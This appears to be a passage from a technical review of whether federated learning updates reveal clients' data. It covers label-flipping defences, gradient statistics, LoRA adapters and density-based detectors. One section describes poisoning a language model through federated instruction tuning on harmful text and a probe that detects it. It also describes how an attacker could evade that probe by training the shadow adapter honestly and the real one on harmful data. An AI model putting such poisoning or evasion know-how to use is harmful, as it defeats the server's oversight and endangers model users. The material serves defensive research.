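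Even in the first round, the formula gives no reason to expect $u_i$ to be distributed like $x$, because weights multiply inputs and need not resemble them. If every client doubled all its inputs, the first gradient step from zero would also double. But a fully trained softmax regression would need weights half as large to keep $w^T x$, and therefore its predictions, the same. Whether updates grow or shrink with the inputs thus depends on how long the clients train.

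### Label flipping does not change the inputs

If an update depended on the inputs alone, label flipping would not change it, and no defence could detect the attack from updates. Taken strictly, the assumption in Appendix B would make LoMar useless against label flipping, the main attack in its experiments.

Suppose client C has the same four inputs as client A but with the labels exchanged, so that 1 and 3 are in class 2 and the zeros are in class 1. C's first update is −0.5η for class 1 and +0.5η for class 2, which is the opposite of A's. Client B's update is identical to A's even though its inputs are different.

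The formula for the first step explains both cases. The term $\pi_r m_r$ is the average input in class $r$, weighted by how common the class is, so it depends on which inputs go with which labels. A detector of label flipping needs this dependence.

Yin and colleagues divided MNIST at random among 40 machines and replaced every label $y$ on two of them with $9-y$, so that 0s became 9s, 1s became 8s and so on. The images on those two machines still came from the same distribution as the rest. The label shares hardly changed either, because the ten digits are about equally common, so the experiment altered almost only the pairing of images with labels. In the first gradient from zero weights, a poisoned machine's row for digit $r$ would be roughly the row for $9-r$ on any other machine.

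With plain averaging, these two machines reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression model from 88.0% to 76.8%. Taking the median of each entry instead raised it to 87.2%. Yin and colleagues point out that the poisoned machines sent only moderate values, so a check for extreme numbers would probably have missed them.

### Gradients in deep networks

In a deep network, a layer receives activations $a$ from the layer below and computes $z = Wa + b$. Backpropagation then works backwards from the loss to find $\delta$, the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of $z$. The gradient for the layer's weights on one example is

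$$\nabla_W = \delta\, a^T$$

so the entry for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is $\delta_i a_j$. Softmax regression is the special case in which $a$ is the raw input and $\delta_i$ is $p_i - 1[y=i]$. In a deeper network no layer has both. The first layer receives the raw input, but its errors depend on every layer above. The final layer has the simple errors, but its activations are features that the network has learned.

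Multiplying two quantities also changes the shape of their distribution. If $\delta_i$ and $a_j$ were independent and both followed a standard bell curve, the distribution of their product would have a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails, with about 2% of values more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.3% for a bell curve.

### The shapes that researchers have measured

Published studies describe gradients as heavy-tailed, Laplacian, log-normal or Gaussian. They disagree partly because some measure the values of all the entries in a single gradient, while others measure how a single parameter's gradient varies between batches of data.

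Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) did both in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*. They kept the parameters of LeNet, a small convolutional network, fixed while computing gradients on thousands of batches of 100 images, then tested the values against two distribution shapes. One was a power law, in which the probability of an extreme value falls slowly, as a power of its size. The table gives the share of tests in which the data were consistent with each shape.

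| Dataset and model | Across parameters: power law | Across parameters: Gaussian | Across batches: power law | Across batches: Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untrained | 76.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 65.1% |
| MNIST, trained | 60.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, untrained | 81.8% | 0.3% | 0% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained | 69.2% | 0% | 0% | 56.6% |

A detector compares different clients' values for the same parameters, so the variation across batches is the closer analogy for IID clients. Across batches, the Gaussian fits most parameters, and Xie and colleagues found that it fits more of them as batches grow, as the averaging argument predicts. Even with batches of 1,000, though, the Gaussian share was well short of 95%. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white and CIFAR-10 pixels take a wide range of colours, yet the gradients have much the same shapes, which also counts against the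 claim that updates literally follow the distribution of the training data.

Most of the other fits describe variation across parameters, often to help compress gradients before sending them. Abdelmoniem, Elzanaty and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Statistical-based Gradient Compression Technique for Distributed Training Systems*, fitted three distributions that are symmetric around zero and sharply peaked there, including the Laplace, which falls off exponentially on both sides. All three matched most of the gradient values of ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with small errors in the tails. *Lossy Gradient Compression* (2022) instead uses the generalized normal distribution, a family that includes both the Laplace and the Gaussian, and suggests that this choice partly reconciles earlier papers that assumed one or the other.

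These shapes change during training even though the data do not, which suggests that they don't come from the inputs. Abdelmoniem and colleagues found gradients more concentrated near zero at iteration 10,000 than at iteration 100. In *How to Attain Communication-Efficient DNN Training?* (2022), gradients from two image networks had heavy tails at epoch 2 and were closer to Gaussian by epoch 100.

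The log-normal result concerns the backpropagated errors $\delta$ rather than the gradients of the weights. In *Neural gradients are near-lognormal*, Chmiel, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the errors' sizes and each candidate distribution. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the gap was 0.22 to 0.46 for the Gaussian and 0.02 to 0.07 for the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Gaussian, because dropping the signs of perfectly Gaussian errors would create a gap of about 0.09, but this is too small to explain the result. Chmiel and colleagues contrast these errors with weights and activations, which have light tails. Quantities computed from the same data in the same network can therefore have quite different distributions.

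### Heavy tails and the data

The averaging argument needs the variance to be finite, and some researchers doubt that it is. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed modelling gradient noise with stable distributions, all of which have infinite variance except the Gaussian. The tail index $\alpha$ measures how heavy the tails are. The probability of exceeding a large value $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, and the variance is infinite if $\alpha$ is below 2.

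*Taming Fat-Tailed ("Heavier-Tailed" with Potentially Infinite Variance) Noise in Federated Learning* (Yang, Qiu and Liu, 2022) estimated this index for the updates of federated clients that trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The index was below 1.15 in every scenario, including with IID data, and the tails became heavier as the clients' data differed more.

This is the most direct measurement of client updates, and it appears to contradict the Gaussian picture. But Yang and colleagues adapted their estimate from the earlier work on centralised training, which Xie and colleagues criticise for treating differences between parameters as random noise. This may partly explain the low index for IID clients. Yang and colleagues also accept that updates may be bounded in practice. In softmax regression on pixels between 0 and 1, every entry of an example's gradient lies between −1 and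 1, so the variance is finite. The trend with non-IID data is easier to accept, and it supports the informative claim.

The best evidence that gradients inherit some of the inputs' shape concerns tails. In *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023), training a simplified transformer on inputs with heavier tails but the same variance produced heavier-tailed gradient noise at the start of training. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, attribute the heavy-tailed gradients of language models to Zipf's law, by which a few words are very common and most are rare. They note that gradient noise is typically more concentrated in computer vision. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also found that the dataset strongly affected the noise,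 especially in layers with few parameters.

Training can create heavy tails from inputs that have none, so heavy-tailed updates do not imply heavy-tailed inputs. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu, 2020) proves this for linear regression on Gaussian inputs. With one input $a$ and a batch size of one, each step multiplies the current weight by $1-\eta a^2$ and then adds a term that depends on the target. At a learning rate of 0.7, an input of 1 multiplies the weight by 0.3, while an input of 2 multiplies it by −1.8. Several large inputs in a row can therefore make the weight enormous.

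In general, the long-run variance becomes infinite once the learning rate reaches

$$\eta_{\text{crit}} = \frac{2b}{\sigma^2(d+b+1)}$$

where $b$ is the batch size, $d$ the number of inputs and $\sigma^2$ their variance. With 100 inputs of variance 1, the threshold is 0.094 for batches of 5 and 0.33 for batches of 20. At a learning rate of 0.2, the same data would thus give infinite variance with the smaller batches and finite variance with the larger ones. The theorem describes the limit of training on an endless stream of fresh data. After any fixed number of steps the variance is still finite, so a client that takes 150 steps would show a milder version of the effect.

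Gradients also depend on the state of the model. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured gradient errors while fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a language model, on a set of test questions. The errors had heavy tails and were generally larger when the parameters were further from their final values, even though the questions stayed the same.

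## Which layers and architectures preserve the link

The gradient for a layer's weights combines the activations entering the layer with the errors backpropagated from the layers above it. Early layers therefore respond most directly to what the inputs look like, and the final layer to how the client labelled them. How much an update reveals about a client's data depends on which layers the server compares and how the clients' data differ.

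### Differences in labels and differences in inputs

*Comparative Evaluation of Clustered Federated Learning Methods* (2024) classifies the differences between clients by which probabilities change. Three kinds are useful for comparing layers:

| Difference | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label skew | Class shares, $P(y)$ | Inputs within a class, $P(x \mid y)$ | One client has mostly 7s |
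| Feature skew | Inputs, $P(x)$ | Labels given the input, $P(y \mid x)$ | One client writes with a marker pen, another with a pencil |
| Concept shift on labels | Labels given the input, $P(y \mid x)$ | Inputs, $P(x)$ | One client labels its 7s as 1s |

Label flipping is a deliberate concept shift. Most experiments on layers instead use label skew, which also changes the inputs, because a client whose labels are mostly 7 has mostly images of 7s. *Discovering Collaboration from Novelty* (2026) defines "clustered feature skew", which would isolate the inputs better. Under this skew, all clients have the same label proportions, but each group of clients has different-looking inputs for the same labels.

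A small example shows why label flipping affects the final layer most. Suppose this layer receives the features (1, 1) and has weights (0.1, 0) for class A and (0, 0.1) for class B, so each class gets a probability of 1/2. If the label is A, the gradient for class A's weights is (−0.5, −0.5), and the error passed back to the layer below is (−0.05, 0.05). Changing the label to B reverses every sign, which changes each entry of the final layer's gradient by 1 but each entry of the error passed back by only 0.1.

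The flipped label therefore also affects the updates to earlier layers, but only weakly when the final layer's weights are small. This may be why Auror's single cut-off selected only features in the final layer. A method that rescaled each layer first might also find a signal in the earlier layers.

### Comparing one layer at a time

*FedClust* (Islam, Javaherian et al., 2024) compared four layers of VGG16, an image classifier with thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Ten clients, in two groups with different classes, trained it on CIFAR-10. The paper measured the Euclidean distance between each pair of clients' weights, separately for layers 1, 7, 14 and 16. The two groups were clear in layer 16, the final layer, but not in the convolutional layers 1 and 7. LeNet-5, a much smaller network, gave similar patterns.

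If all clients start from the same model, as they do in FedClust, the distances between their updates are the same as these distances between their weights, because the starting weights cancel when one client's update is subtracted from another's.

Rajani, Dematties and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Predictions of Data Distributions Across Federated Internet-of-Things Devices*, used 100 clients, ten for each class. In one version, 80% of a client's images came from its dominant class and the rest came equally from the other nine. After one epoch of training, they plotted the clients' weights in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. The weights clustered by dominant class, both for a perceptron on MNIST and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

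They then plotted each layer of the CIFAR-10 network separately. In the early convolutional layers, clients with similar-looking classes were close together, such as cats and dogs, cars and trucks, and planes and ships. In the final layer, the arrangement of the clusters seemed arbitrary.

Both studies found that the final layer distinguishes between clients with different labels. The choice of groups may explain their apparent disagreement about the early layers. Islam and colleagues number their two groups 1 to 5 and 6 to 10. If these are the CIFAR-10 classes in their usual order, each group has two kinds of vehicle and three kinds of animal, and each of the three similar pairs above is split between the groups. Early layers that respond to appearance would then not clearly separate the two groups, even if they reflected the images well. The numbers could also refer to the ten clients,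 in which case the classes in each group are unknown.

Whether groups of clients can be detected also depends on how their weights are compared. Suppose two groups differ by 1 in a single weight, and each of a layer's 1,000 weights also varies randomly between clients with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two clients in the same group are typically 4.47 apart and two in different groups 4.58 apart. Random variation changes each distance by about 0.1, so the groups would be hard to see in a table of distances. PCA would probably find them, because the clients vary much more in that one weight than in any other.

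Neither layer-by-layer experiment separates the effect of labels from that of image features, because clients with different labels always had different images. Rajani and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of images by using an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and uses no labels. On MNIST, its weights still formed strong clusters by dominant digit, so differences in the inputs alone can separate clients. An experiment could isolate the effect of labels by giving clients the same images with different labels and comparing each layer. Sattler and colleagues swapped labels and found that the clients separated, but their study compared whole updates rather than individual layers.

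In *SenseCrypt*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) also compared whole models, using AlexNet, an older convolutional network. They divided 20 clients into five groups of four, gave each group two CIFAR-10 classes and trained for one iteration. They then calculated each parameter's "sensitivity", roughly how much the loss would change if the parameter were set to zero, which they approximated by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. Within groups, the map of distances between clients' sensitivities closely matched the map of differences in their data, but the match was weaker overall.

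This supports the informative claim under label skew, but sensitivity would be poor at detecting flipped labels. Flipping a label often reverses the gradient's sign, and gradients of 0.2 and −0.2 for the same weight give the same sensitivity.

Li, Yan and colleagues also report that adding privacy noise reduced the accuracy of grouping clients only when the privacy budget fell below 0.2. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, which at that budget gives the noise in each entry a standard deviation about 24 times the maximum length of the entire sensitivity vector. The experiment presumably used much less noise, so it is weak evidence that the link survives privacy protection.

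### Logistic regression

Logistic regression has only one layer, so label and input differences affect the same weights. The biases help to tell them apart. On the first step from zero weights, the bias changes depend only on the class shares, so feature skew alone changes the weights but not the biases, while label skew changes both.

Label flipping usually alters both as well, but a client that swaps equal numbers of 1s and 7s leaves its label shares unchanged. Its first bias update would look like an honest client's, and the attack would be visible only in the weights. Yin and colleagues' experiment with reversed digit labels is close to this case. The median succeeded there, which is good evidence that the weights of logistic regression preserve the pairing of images with labels.

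### Small convolutional networks

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and applies the same weights at each position. The filter's gradient is therefore a sum over positions as well as over examples. In LeNet-5, a first-layer filter covers 5 × 5 pixels and has 784 positions on a 32 × 32 image. The filter's update reflects the edges and colours in a client's images but not where they were. Many classes share edges and colours, so labels could be harder to recover from the early layers than from the final one.

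Islam and colleagues' accuracy results are an indirect measure of the link. FedClust groups clients by the distances between their final layers after brief local training, then trains one model per group. PACFL instead groups clients using a compact summary of their data. The table gives average accuracy on each client's own test data when every client had 20% of the classes.

| Dataset and model | Each client alone | FedAvg | PACFL | FedClust |
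|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 79.7% | 50.3% | 88.4% | 95.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 95.7% | 77.1% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 80.3% | 81.4% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-9 | 33.2% | 53.7% | 71.1% | 73.4% |

Grouping clients by the final layer worked at least as well as grouping them by a summary of their data. But the test used label skew, where the final layer should do best, and accuracy also depends on how many groups each method forms. The final layer may be less informative under feature skew. *FedDAG* (2026) combined feature skew with label skew by giving clients different image corruptions or styles, such as photographs and sketches. It had the best accuracy on all four benchmarks and attributes its lead to a data-based similarity measure, which estimated feature similarity more accurately than existing approaches.

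A small convolutional network's weights can also reveal the share of each label in a client's data. Rajani and colleagues simulated 10,000 clients with known label shares, reduced each client's trained weights to ten numbers with PCA, and trained a second network to predict the shares from those numbers. They describe its accuracy on new clients as near-perfect. Adding noise to the gradients did not stop the attack until there was so much noise that the shared model could not learn. The attacker needed sample images similar to the clients' own, and attacked only in the first round.

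### Deeper networks with batch normalisation

Many deep image networks use batch normalisation. For each channel (the output of one filter), it subtracts the average over the batch and divides by the standard deviation. The network then applies a learned scale and shift.

Normalization can hide some feature skew. If one client's activations in a channel are 1 and 3 and another's are 10 and 30, both pairs become −1 and 1 after normalization. A client with uniformly higher-contrast images may therefore send nearly the same updates for later layers as other clients. Normalization does not hide label flipping, because flipping changes the errors rather than the scale of the activations.

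Batch normalisation also links updates to the data more directly, through running averages of each channel's mean and variance. In many systems, clients send these averages to the server with the weights. In the first batch normalisation layer, the averages summarise how the client's images respond to each filter. They are closer to a description of the input distribution than any gradient is, although they give only two numbers per channel. The server doesn't receive this information if clients keep the averages local.

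The size of an update becomes harder to interpret as training proceeds. Doubling the weights that feed into a batch-normalisation layer leaves its output unchanged but halves their gradient, so the same data can produce a smaller update late in training because the weights have grown. This affects comparisons between rounds more than those between clients in one round.

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of batch normalisation on whether updates reflect client data. The closest measurement is the CIFAR-100 row above, which used ResNet-9, because residual networks normally include batch normalisation. FedClust beat PACFL by 2.3 percentage points there, so the final layer of a deeper network can apparently still be used to identify similar clients. LoMar's small lead on SqueezeNet is less informative because the attack did little damage.

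### Transformers and low-rank adapters

A text transformer begins with a table of embeddings, with one row of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). If clients train the whole model with plain gradient steps, the rows that change reveal which tokens their data contain, as in McMahan and colleagues' example. This does not work if the model uses the same table to predict the next token, because training then changes every row. For transformers trained in full, the available measurement is by Li, Ngai and Voigt, who found that clients' whole FedAvg updates were less aligned when their data were non-IID. It does not show which layers were responsible.

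Federated tuning of language models usually updates far fewer parameters, through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The original weights $W_0$ stay frozen and the client trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that a layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

$A$ reduces the input $x$ to a few numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the output. Clients normally start with a random $A$ and with $B$ at zero. If $g$ is the error at the layer's output, the gradients for one input are

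$$\nabla_B = g\,(Ax)^T, \qquad \nabla_A = B^T g\,x^T$$

Because $B$ starts at zero, the first step changes only $B$. The update to $B$ depends on the input only through $Ax$, which loses information. For example, if $A = (1, 1)$, the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) both become 4. Two clients with these inputs and the same error would send the same first update.

In *CF-LoRA*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had twelve clients train RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. All clients started from identical adapters. As label skew increased, the cosine distance between clients' $B$ matrices grew quickly, while their $A$ matrices stayed similar.

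Similar $A$ matrices are weak evidence that clients have similar data. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, tuned LLaMA2-7B for classification and summarisation. The $A$ matrices were very similar across the two tasks when both started from the same random values. With different starting values, they had little in common even for the same task. $A$ barely changed during training, so comparing these matrices mostly compares the clients' starting values.

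Ban and Ji also found that $B$ depended less on the starting numbers. They compared the spaces that the matrices' columns span, using the angles between them. The gradient formula suggests why these spaces can agree even when the entries of $B$ differ. Suppose $g = (1, 2)$. If $Ax = 4$, the gradient for $B$ is (4, 8), and if a different $A$ gives $Ax = -2$, it is (−2, −4). Both gradients lie on the same line, so the angle between the spaces is zero, but the cosine similarity between the gradients is −1. *HiLoRA* (2026) groups clients by angles of this kind. A server that measures ordinary distances should first ensure that all clients start with the same $A$.

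#### Depth in language models

*FedTreeLoRA* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two clients at all 24 layers of RoBERTa-Large. The clients trained the model to judge whether a sentence answers a question. In the IID case they had the same label shares, and in the non-IID case one had an 80/20 split and the other 20/80. The distance between their $A$ matrices was almost the same in both cases at every layer. The distance between their $B$ matrices was also similar in the early layers, but in the deeper layers it was much larger in the non-IID case.

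This agrees with FedClust's results on images, since label skew again had its clearest effect near the output. In a second experiment by Bian and colleagues, sixteen clients with four different language tasks were in one group in the early layers and had split into four groups, one per task, by the deep layers. This shows that the tasks can be separated, but the steady progression is partly built into the method, because the algorithm takes every grouping from a single tree and allows the number of groups only to stay the same or rise with depth. *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found four groups of clients from the cosine similarity of their $B$ matrices, but it did not compare layers.

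These differences between $B$ matrices are real, but some clustering methods find them better than others. Yi and colleagues grouped clients by their $B$ matrices and trained a separate adapter for each group. Average accuracy on five language test sets was 90.5% with hierarchical clustering, 89.1% with k-means and 88.0% with random groups. K-means did no better than random grouping on three of the five.

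The gap widened with the most skewed data, where group-specific adapters scored 93.9% and one shared adapter scored 78.4%. This probably overstates the benefit of group-specific adapters, because each client's test data had the same label mix as its training data. For a client with 95% positive reviews, a model could score 95% by always answering "positive".

Yi and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16, an image transformer. Their method averaged 84.8% over four datasets, compared with 81.9% for a single shared adapter. They report no distances between clients for this model, so the link between its updates and the data is still unmeasured.

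### Updates trained on harmful text

In federated instruction tuning, clients train a language model on examples of requests and good responses. A malicious client can replace its examples with harmful ones. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) calls this attack stealthy because the server can hardly distinguish benign from malicious clients by comparing their models. *ProtegoFed* (2026), however, argues that poisoned data in general teach the model a different mapping and that this difference is visible in the gradients.

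*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LoRA updates reveal that a client trained on harmful data. Ten clients, each with 500 examples, tuned Llama3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, and the server picked three clients per round. Honest clients used real conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Malicious clients used harmful examples from BeaverTails or from MaliciousGen, a generated dataset.

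Tao and colleagues' detector is a "probe", a logistic regression classifier that takes as input only the direction, not the length, of the change in the $B$ matrices of the model's first layer. They trained it in advance on labelled updates from simulated honest and malicious clients. They applied it in three ways: to every local training step, to the client's final update, and to a separate "shadow" adapter that the client trains only for detection. The shadow adapter does not follow the changing shared model, so its updates stay comparable between rounds.

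The table gives detection rates and then false positive rates for Llama3.1-8B with 30% malicious clients.

| Harmful and honest data | Every step | Final update | Shadow adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, LMSYS-Chat | 98%, 4.8% | 100%, 7.5% | 100%, 0% |
| BeaverTails, WildChat | 100%, 11.8% | 100%, 2.5% | 100%, 0% |
| MaliciousGen, LMSYS-Chat | 99%, 7.8% | 100%, 7.5% | 100%, 0% |
| MaliciousGen, WildChat | 100%, 9.8% | 100%, 5.0% | 100%, 0% |

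With between 20% and 50% malicious clients, the shadow adapter's detection rate was at least 99.3% and its false positive rate was at most 0.6%. These are the best available measurements of whether harmful text makes a language model's updates distinguishable from benign ones, and they are strong evidence that it does in this setting.

The sample is small, though. The percentages for final updates are consistent with 60 updates per test, the number three clients per round would send over 20 rounds. The 7.5% false positive rate would then mean that three of 40 honest updates were wrongly flagged, and many of those 40 would have come from the same few clients.

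It is also unclear whether the probe detects harmful text or just other differences between the datasets. BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat probably differ in length, format and subject as well as in harmfulness. Tao and colleagues removed overlapping examples from the probe's training data, but appear to have trained it on the same datasets the clients used. A stronger test would use harmful text from a new source and include honest clients whose harmless text discusses the same dangerous subjects.

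The probe can succeed on the first layer even though deep layers best separated Bian and colleagues' two clients. Those clients had the same kind of text with different label shares, whereas harmful conversations differ from ordinary ones in the text itself, so an early layer can respond to the difference directly. In language modelling, the labels are also words from the text, so a change in subject affects both the inputs and the labels.

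#### Why older defences miss the difference

Tao and colleagues also tested older defences. Multi-Krum averages the updates closest to their neighbours, and DnC removes updates that stand out along the direction of greatest variation. The table gives the percentage of the tuned model's responses that passed a pattern-matching safety check, using BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat with 30% malicious clients.

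| Method | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 90.8% | 97.7% |
| Plain averaging | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% | 72.9% |
| FoolsGold | 53.3% | 72.1% |
| DnC | 60.0% | 80.6% |
| Probe on final update | 84.4% | 69.0% |
| Probe on shadow adapter | 91.9% | 97.9% |

The older methods' poor results on Llama are consistent with the claim that malicious clients are hard to find by comparing models. The probe does not contradict this, because it uses labelled examples to find the direction that separates malicious updates from the rest. Malicious updates can differ in that direction without being unusually far from the others overall.

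Small rounds put the older methods at a further disadvantage. When three of ten clients are malicious and each round samples three, the attackers outnumber the honest clients in 18% of rounds, making any honest update the outlier. The probe evaluates each update separately, so it does not need an honest majority.

In the Qwen column, the probe did worse than Multi-Krum and DnC when applied to the final update. Tao and colleagues found that its precision on Llama fell over the rounds as the shared model changed, and that a probe trained for one base model may work poorly on another. Every client must also start with the same random numbers used in the probe's training because, by the LoRA gradient formula, a different $A$ changes the entries of $B$'s update even when the text is the same.

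The shadow adapter avoids most of the drift, but it doubles the number of trainable parameters and the reported GPU memory, which rises from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes. It also relies on the client to train it honestly. The attackers in these tests changed only their data, but an attacker who also broke the protocol could train the shadow adapter on harmless conversations and the real one on harmful text.

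## Whether density can be estimated from a few high-dimensional updates

In LoMar's MNIST experiment, the server receives 1,100 updates of 7,850 numbers each: 784 weights and a bias for each of the ten digits. Even if these updates followed the distribution of the images, the server would have to estimate a density in hundreds of dimensions from about a thousand points, which is very difficult according to statistical theory. However, a detector may not need an accurate density estimate.

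### How many points a density estimate needs

With narrow bumps, a kernel density estimate depends on the few points that happen to be nearby. According to the lecture notes in Carnegie Mellon University's *Density Estimation*, the variance is about $1/(nh^d)$ for $n$ points, bandwidth $h$ and $d$ dimensions. Halving the bandwidth therefore doubles the variance in one dimension and multiplies it by $2^{785}$ in 785 dimensions. With the best compromise between variance and blurring, the squared error shrinks as

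$$n^{-4/(4+d)}$$

and no other estimator improves on this rate if all that is known about the density is that its second derivatives are bounded.

If we ignore constants, matching the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension takes $100^{(4+d)/5}$ points in $d$ dimensions. *The curse of dimensionality* calculates that three dimensions require about six times as many points as one, and that eight require 63,096 points. The table applies the formula to LoMar, which makes the problem somewhat easier by estimating a separate density for each class.

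| Dataset | Updates available | Parameters per class | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,100 | 785 | about $10^{316}$ |
| KDDCup99 | 26 | 42 | about $10^{18}$ |
| Amazon | 55 | 10,001 | about $10^{4002}$ |

By the same formula, 1,100 updates are enough for between three and four dimensions.

These figures depend on how error is measured. Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, found that substantially smaller samples are enough when the error is absolute rather than squared. The difference matters in moderate dimensions, but it is unlikely to close a gap of 300 orders of magnitude.

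The Carnegie Mellon University notes suggest a more promising approach, which is to keep the bandwidth fixed and estimate a blurred version of the density. The error then shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any number of dimensions. A blurred density might be enough for a detector, which only needs to find where updates are concentrated. However, this guarantee covers absolute error, and relative error matters for LoMar because it divides one density by another. For updates with $d$ independent standard Gaussian entries and a bandwidth of 1, reducing the relative error to 100% takes roughly $(4/3)^{d/2}$ updates even where the density is highest, which is about 4 updates in ten dimensions and $10^{49}$ in 785.

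Outlier detection can nevertheless work with far fewer points than the theory requires. Tang and He tested their density ratio, which LoMar adopts, on datasets with 16 to 36 features. One had 30 features and 357 points, where the formula requires about 40 trillion. The ratio still generally ranked outliers better than four other methods did. Ranking points by how isolated they are is evidently easier than estimating a density.

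### Distances between random points

Take two independent updates whose $d$ entries each follow a standard bell curve. The difference in each entry has a variance of 2, so the squared distance between the updates averages $2d$. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{8d}$, which makes the relative spread

$$\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2d} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}$$

For points drawn independently from a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two points is 100% of its mean, so some pairs are much closer than others. In 7,850 dimensions, the mean is 15,700 and the standard deviation is 251, or 1.6% of the mean, so almost every pair has a squared distance within 1,000 of 15,700.

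A Gaussian kernel of width $h$ gives a neighbour at distance $D$ a weight of $e^{-D^2/2h^2}$. With a width of 1, a difference of 251 in squared distance changes the weight by a factor of $e^{125}$, or about $10^{54}$. Even the squared distances from an update to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, out of 1,099, typically differ by about 45. The nearest neighbour then gets billions of times more weight than any other, so the density estimate depends almost entirely on the distance to that neighbour.

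A wider kernel shares the weight more evenly. The table compares two neighbours whose squared distances differ by one standard deviation.

| Kernel width | Weight of nearer neighbour ÷ weight of farther one |
|---|---|
| 1 | about $10^{54}$ |
| 5 | 150 |
| 16 | 1.6 |
| 125 | 1.008 |

At a width of 125, about the typical distance between updates, every neighbour counts almost equally and the density looks nearly the same everywhere. The range of useful widths is narrow, and it shifts with the scale of the updates. If each entry of an update had a standard deviation of 0.001, a width of 1 would act like a width of 1,000 in the table. Li and colleagues treat the width as a constant for the user to choose, and write that finding the best value is not the goal of their paper.

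The kernel printed in LoMar uses the plain distance in its exponent and behaves quite differently. Distances in the Gaussian example have a standard deviation of about 1 in any number of dimensions, so at width 1, a difference of one standard deviation in distance changes the weight by a factor of only 1.6. The proofs in LoMar's appendix use the squared distance, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between the two, and the choice could matter more than the value of $h$.

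Attacks can still be detected in high dimensions because small shifts in many parameters add up. If an attack moves each of the 1,570 parameters for two digits by half a standard deviation, it adds 392 to the squared distance from honest updates, which is more than the random spread of 251. Averaging over many neighbours makes the shift even clearer.

An attack on a few parameters is much harder to detect. Moving one entry by five standard deviations would be obvious from that entry alone, but it adds only 25 to the squared distance. Splitting the update by class helps only a little, because the random spread within one class is still 79. This is a problem for LoMar, because Li and colleagues motivate it with malicious updates that stay close to clean ones by changing only a few parameters.

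### Whether updates have fewer effective dimensions

Real updates, however, differ greatly from independent Gaussian noise. In softmax regression, a pixel that is black in every image produces no gradient, so its weights never change. Neighbouring pixels also tend to be bright together, so the updates to their weights are correlated.

The distance calculation can allow for this. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the updates along each of their principal components. For Gaussian updates, the relative spread of squared distances is $\sqrt{2/d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

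$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

is the effective dimension. It equals $d$ when all directions vary equally and falls towards 1 as a single direction dominates. A server could estimate it from the distances it already computes. A spread of 20%, for example, would mean about 50 effective dimensions.

A few high-variance directions don't necessarily make the effective dimension small. If ten directions have a variance of 100 and the other 7,840 have a variance of 1, the effective dimension is still 725. Raising the ten variances to 10,000 reduces it to about 12, for which the earlier formula gives a rough requirement of two million updates.

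The best recent measurements come from *Exploiting Correlations in Federated Learning* (Edin, Kieffer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing updates. Twenty clients trained LeNet on MNIST and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and the researchers measured how much of the updates' energy (the sum of their squared entries) a small set of directions captured. For LeNet with IID data, the overlap between clients started high and fell substantially later in training. When each client had at most four of the ten labels, the overlap started lower but was steadier. For ResNet18, the overlap was higher with non-IID data than with IID data.

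One of Edin and colleagues' compression schemes uses directions shared between clients only if four directions capture at least 80% of the energy of the 20 updates. On ResNet18 the scheme relied heavily on its fallback, so four directions often captured less than that. Edin and colleagues advise designers to measure these correlations in each deployment rather than assume them, which seems right for detectors too.

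Even a high overlap would overstate the case for density estimation, because the captured energy includes the average update. Suppose every client sends the same vector of length 10 plus its own random vector of length 1. One direction captures about 99% of the energy, but the shared vector cancels when the server subtracts one update from another, leaving differences between clients that spread over every dimension.

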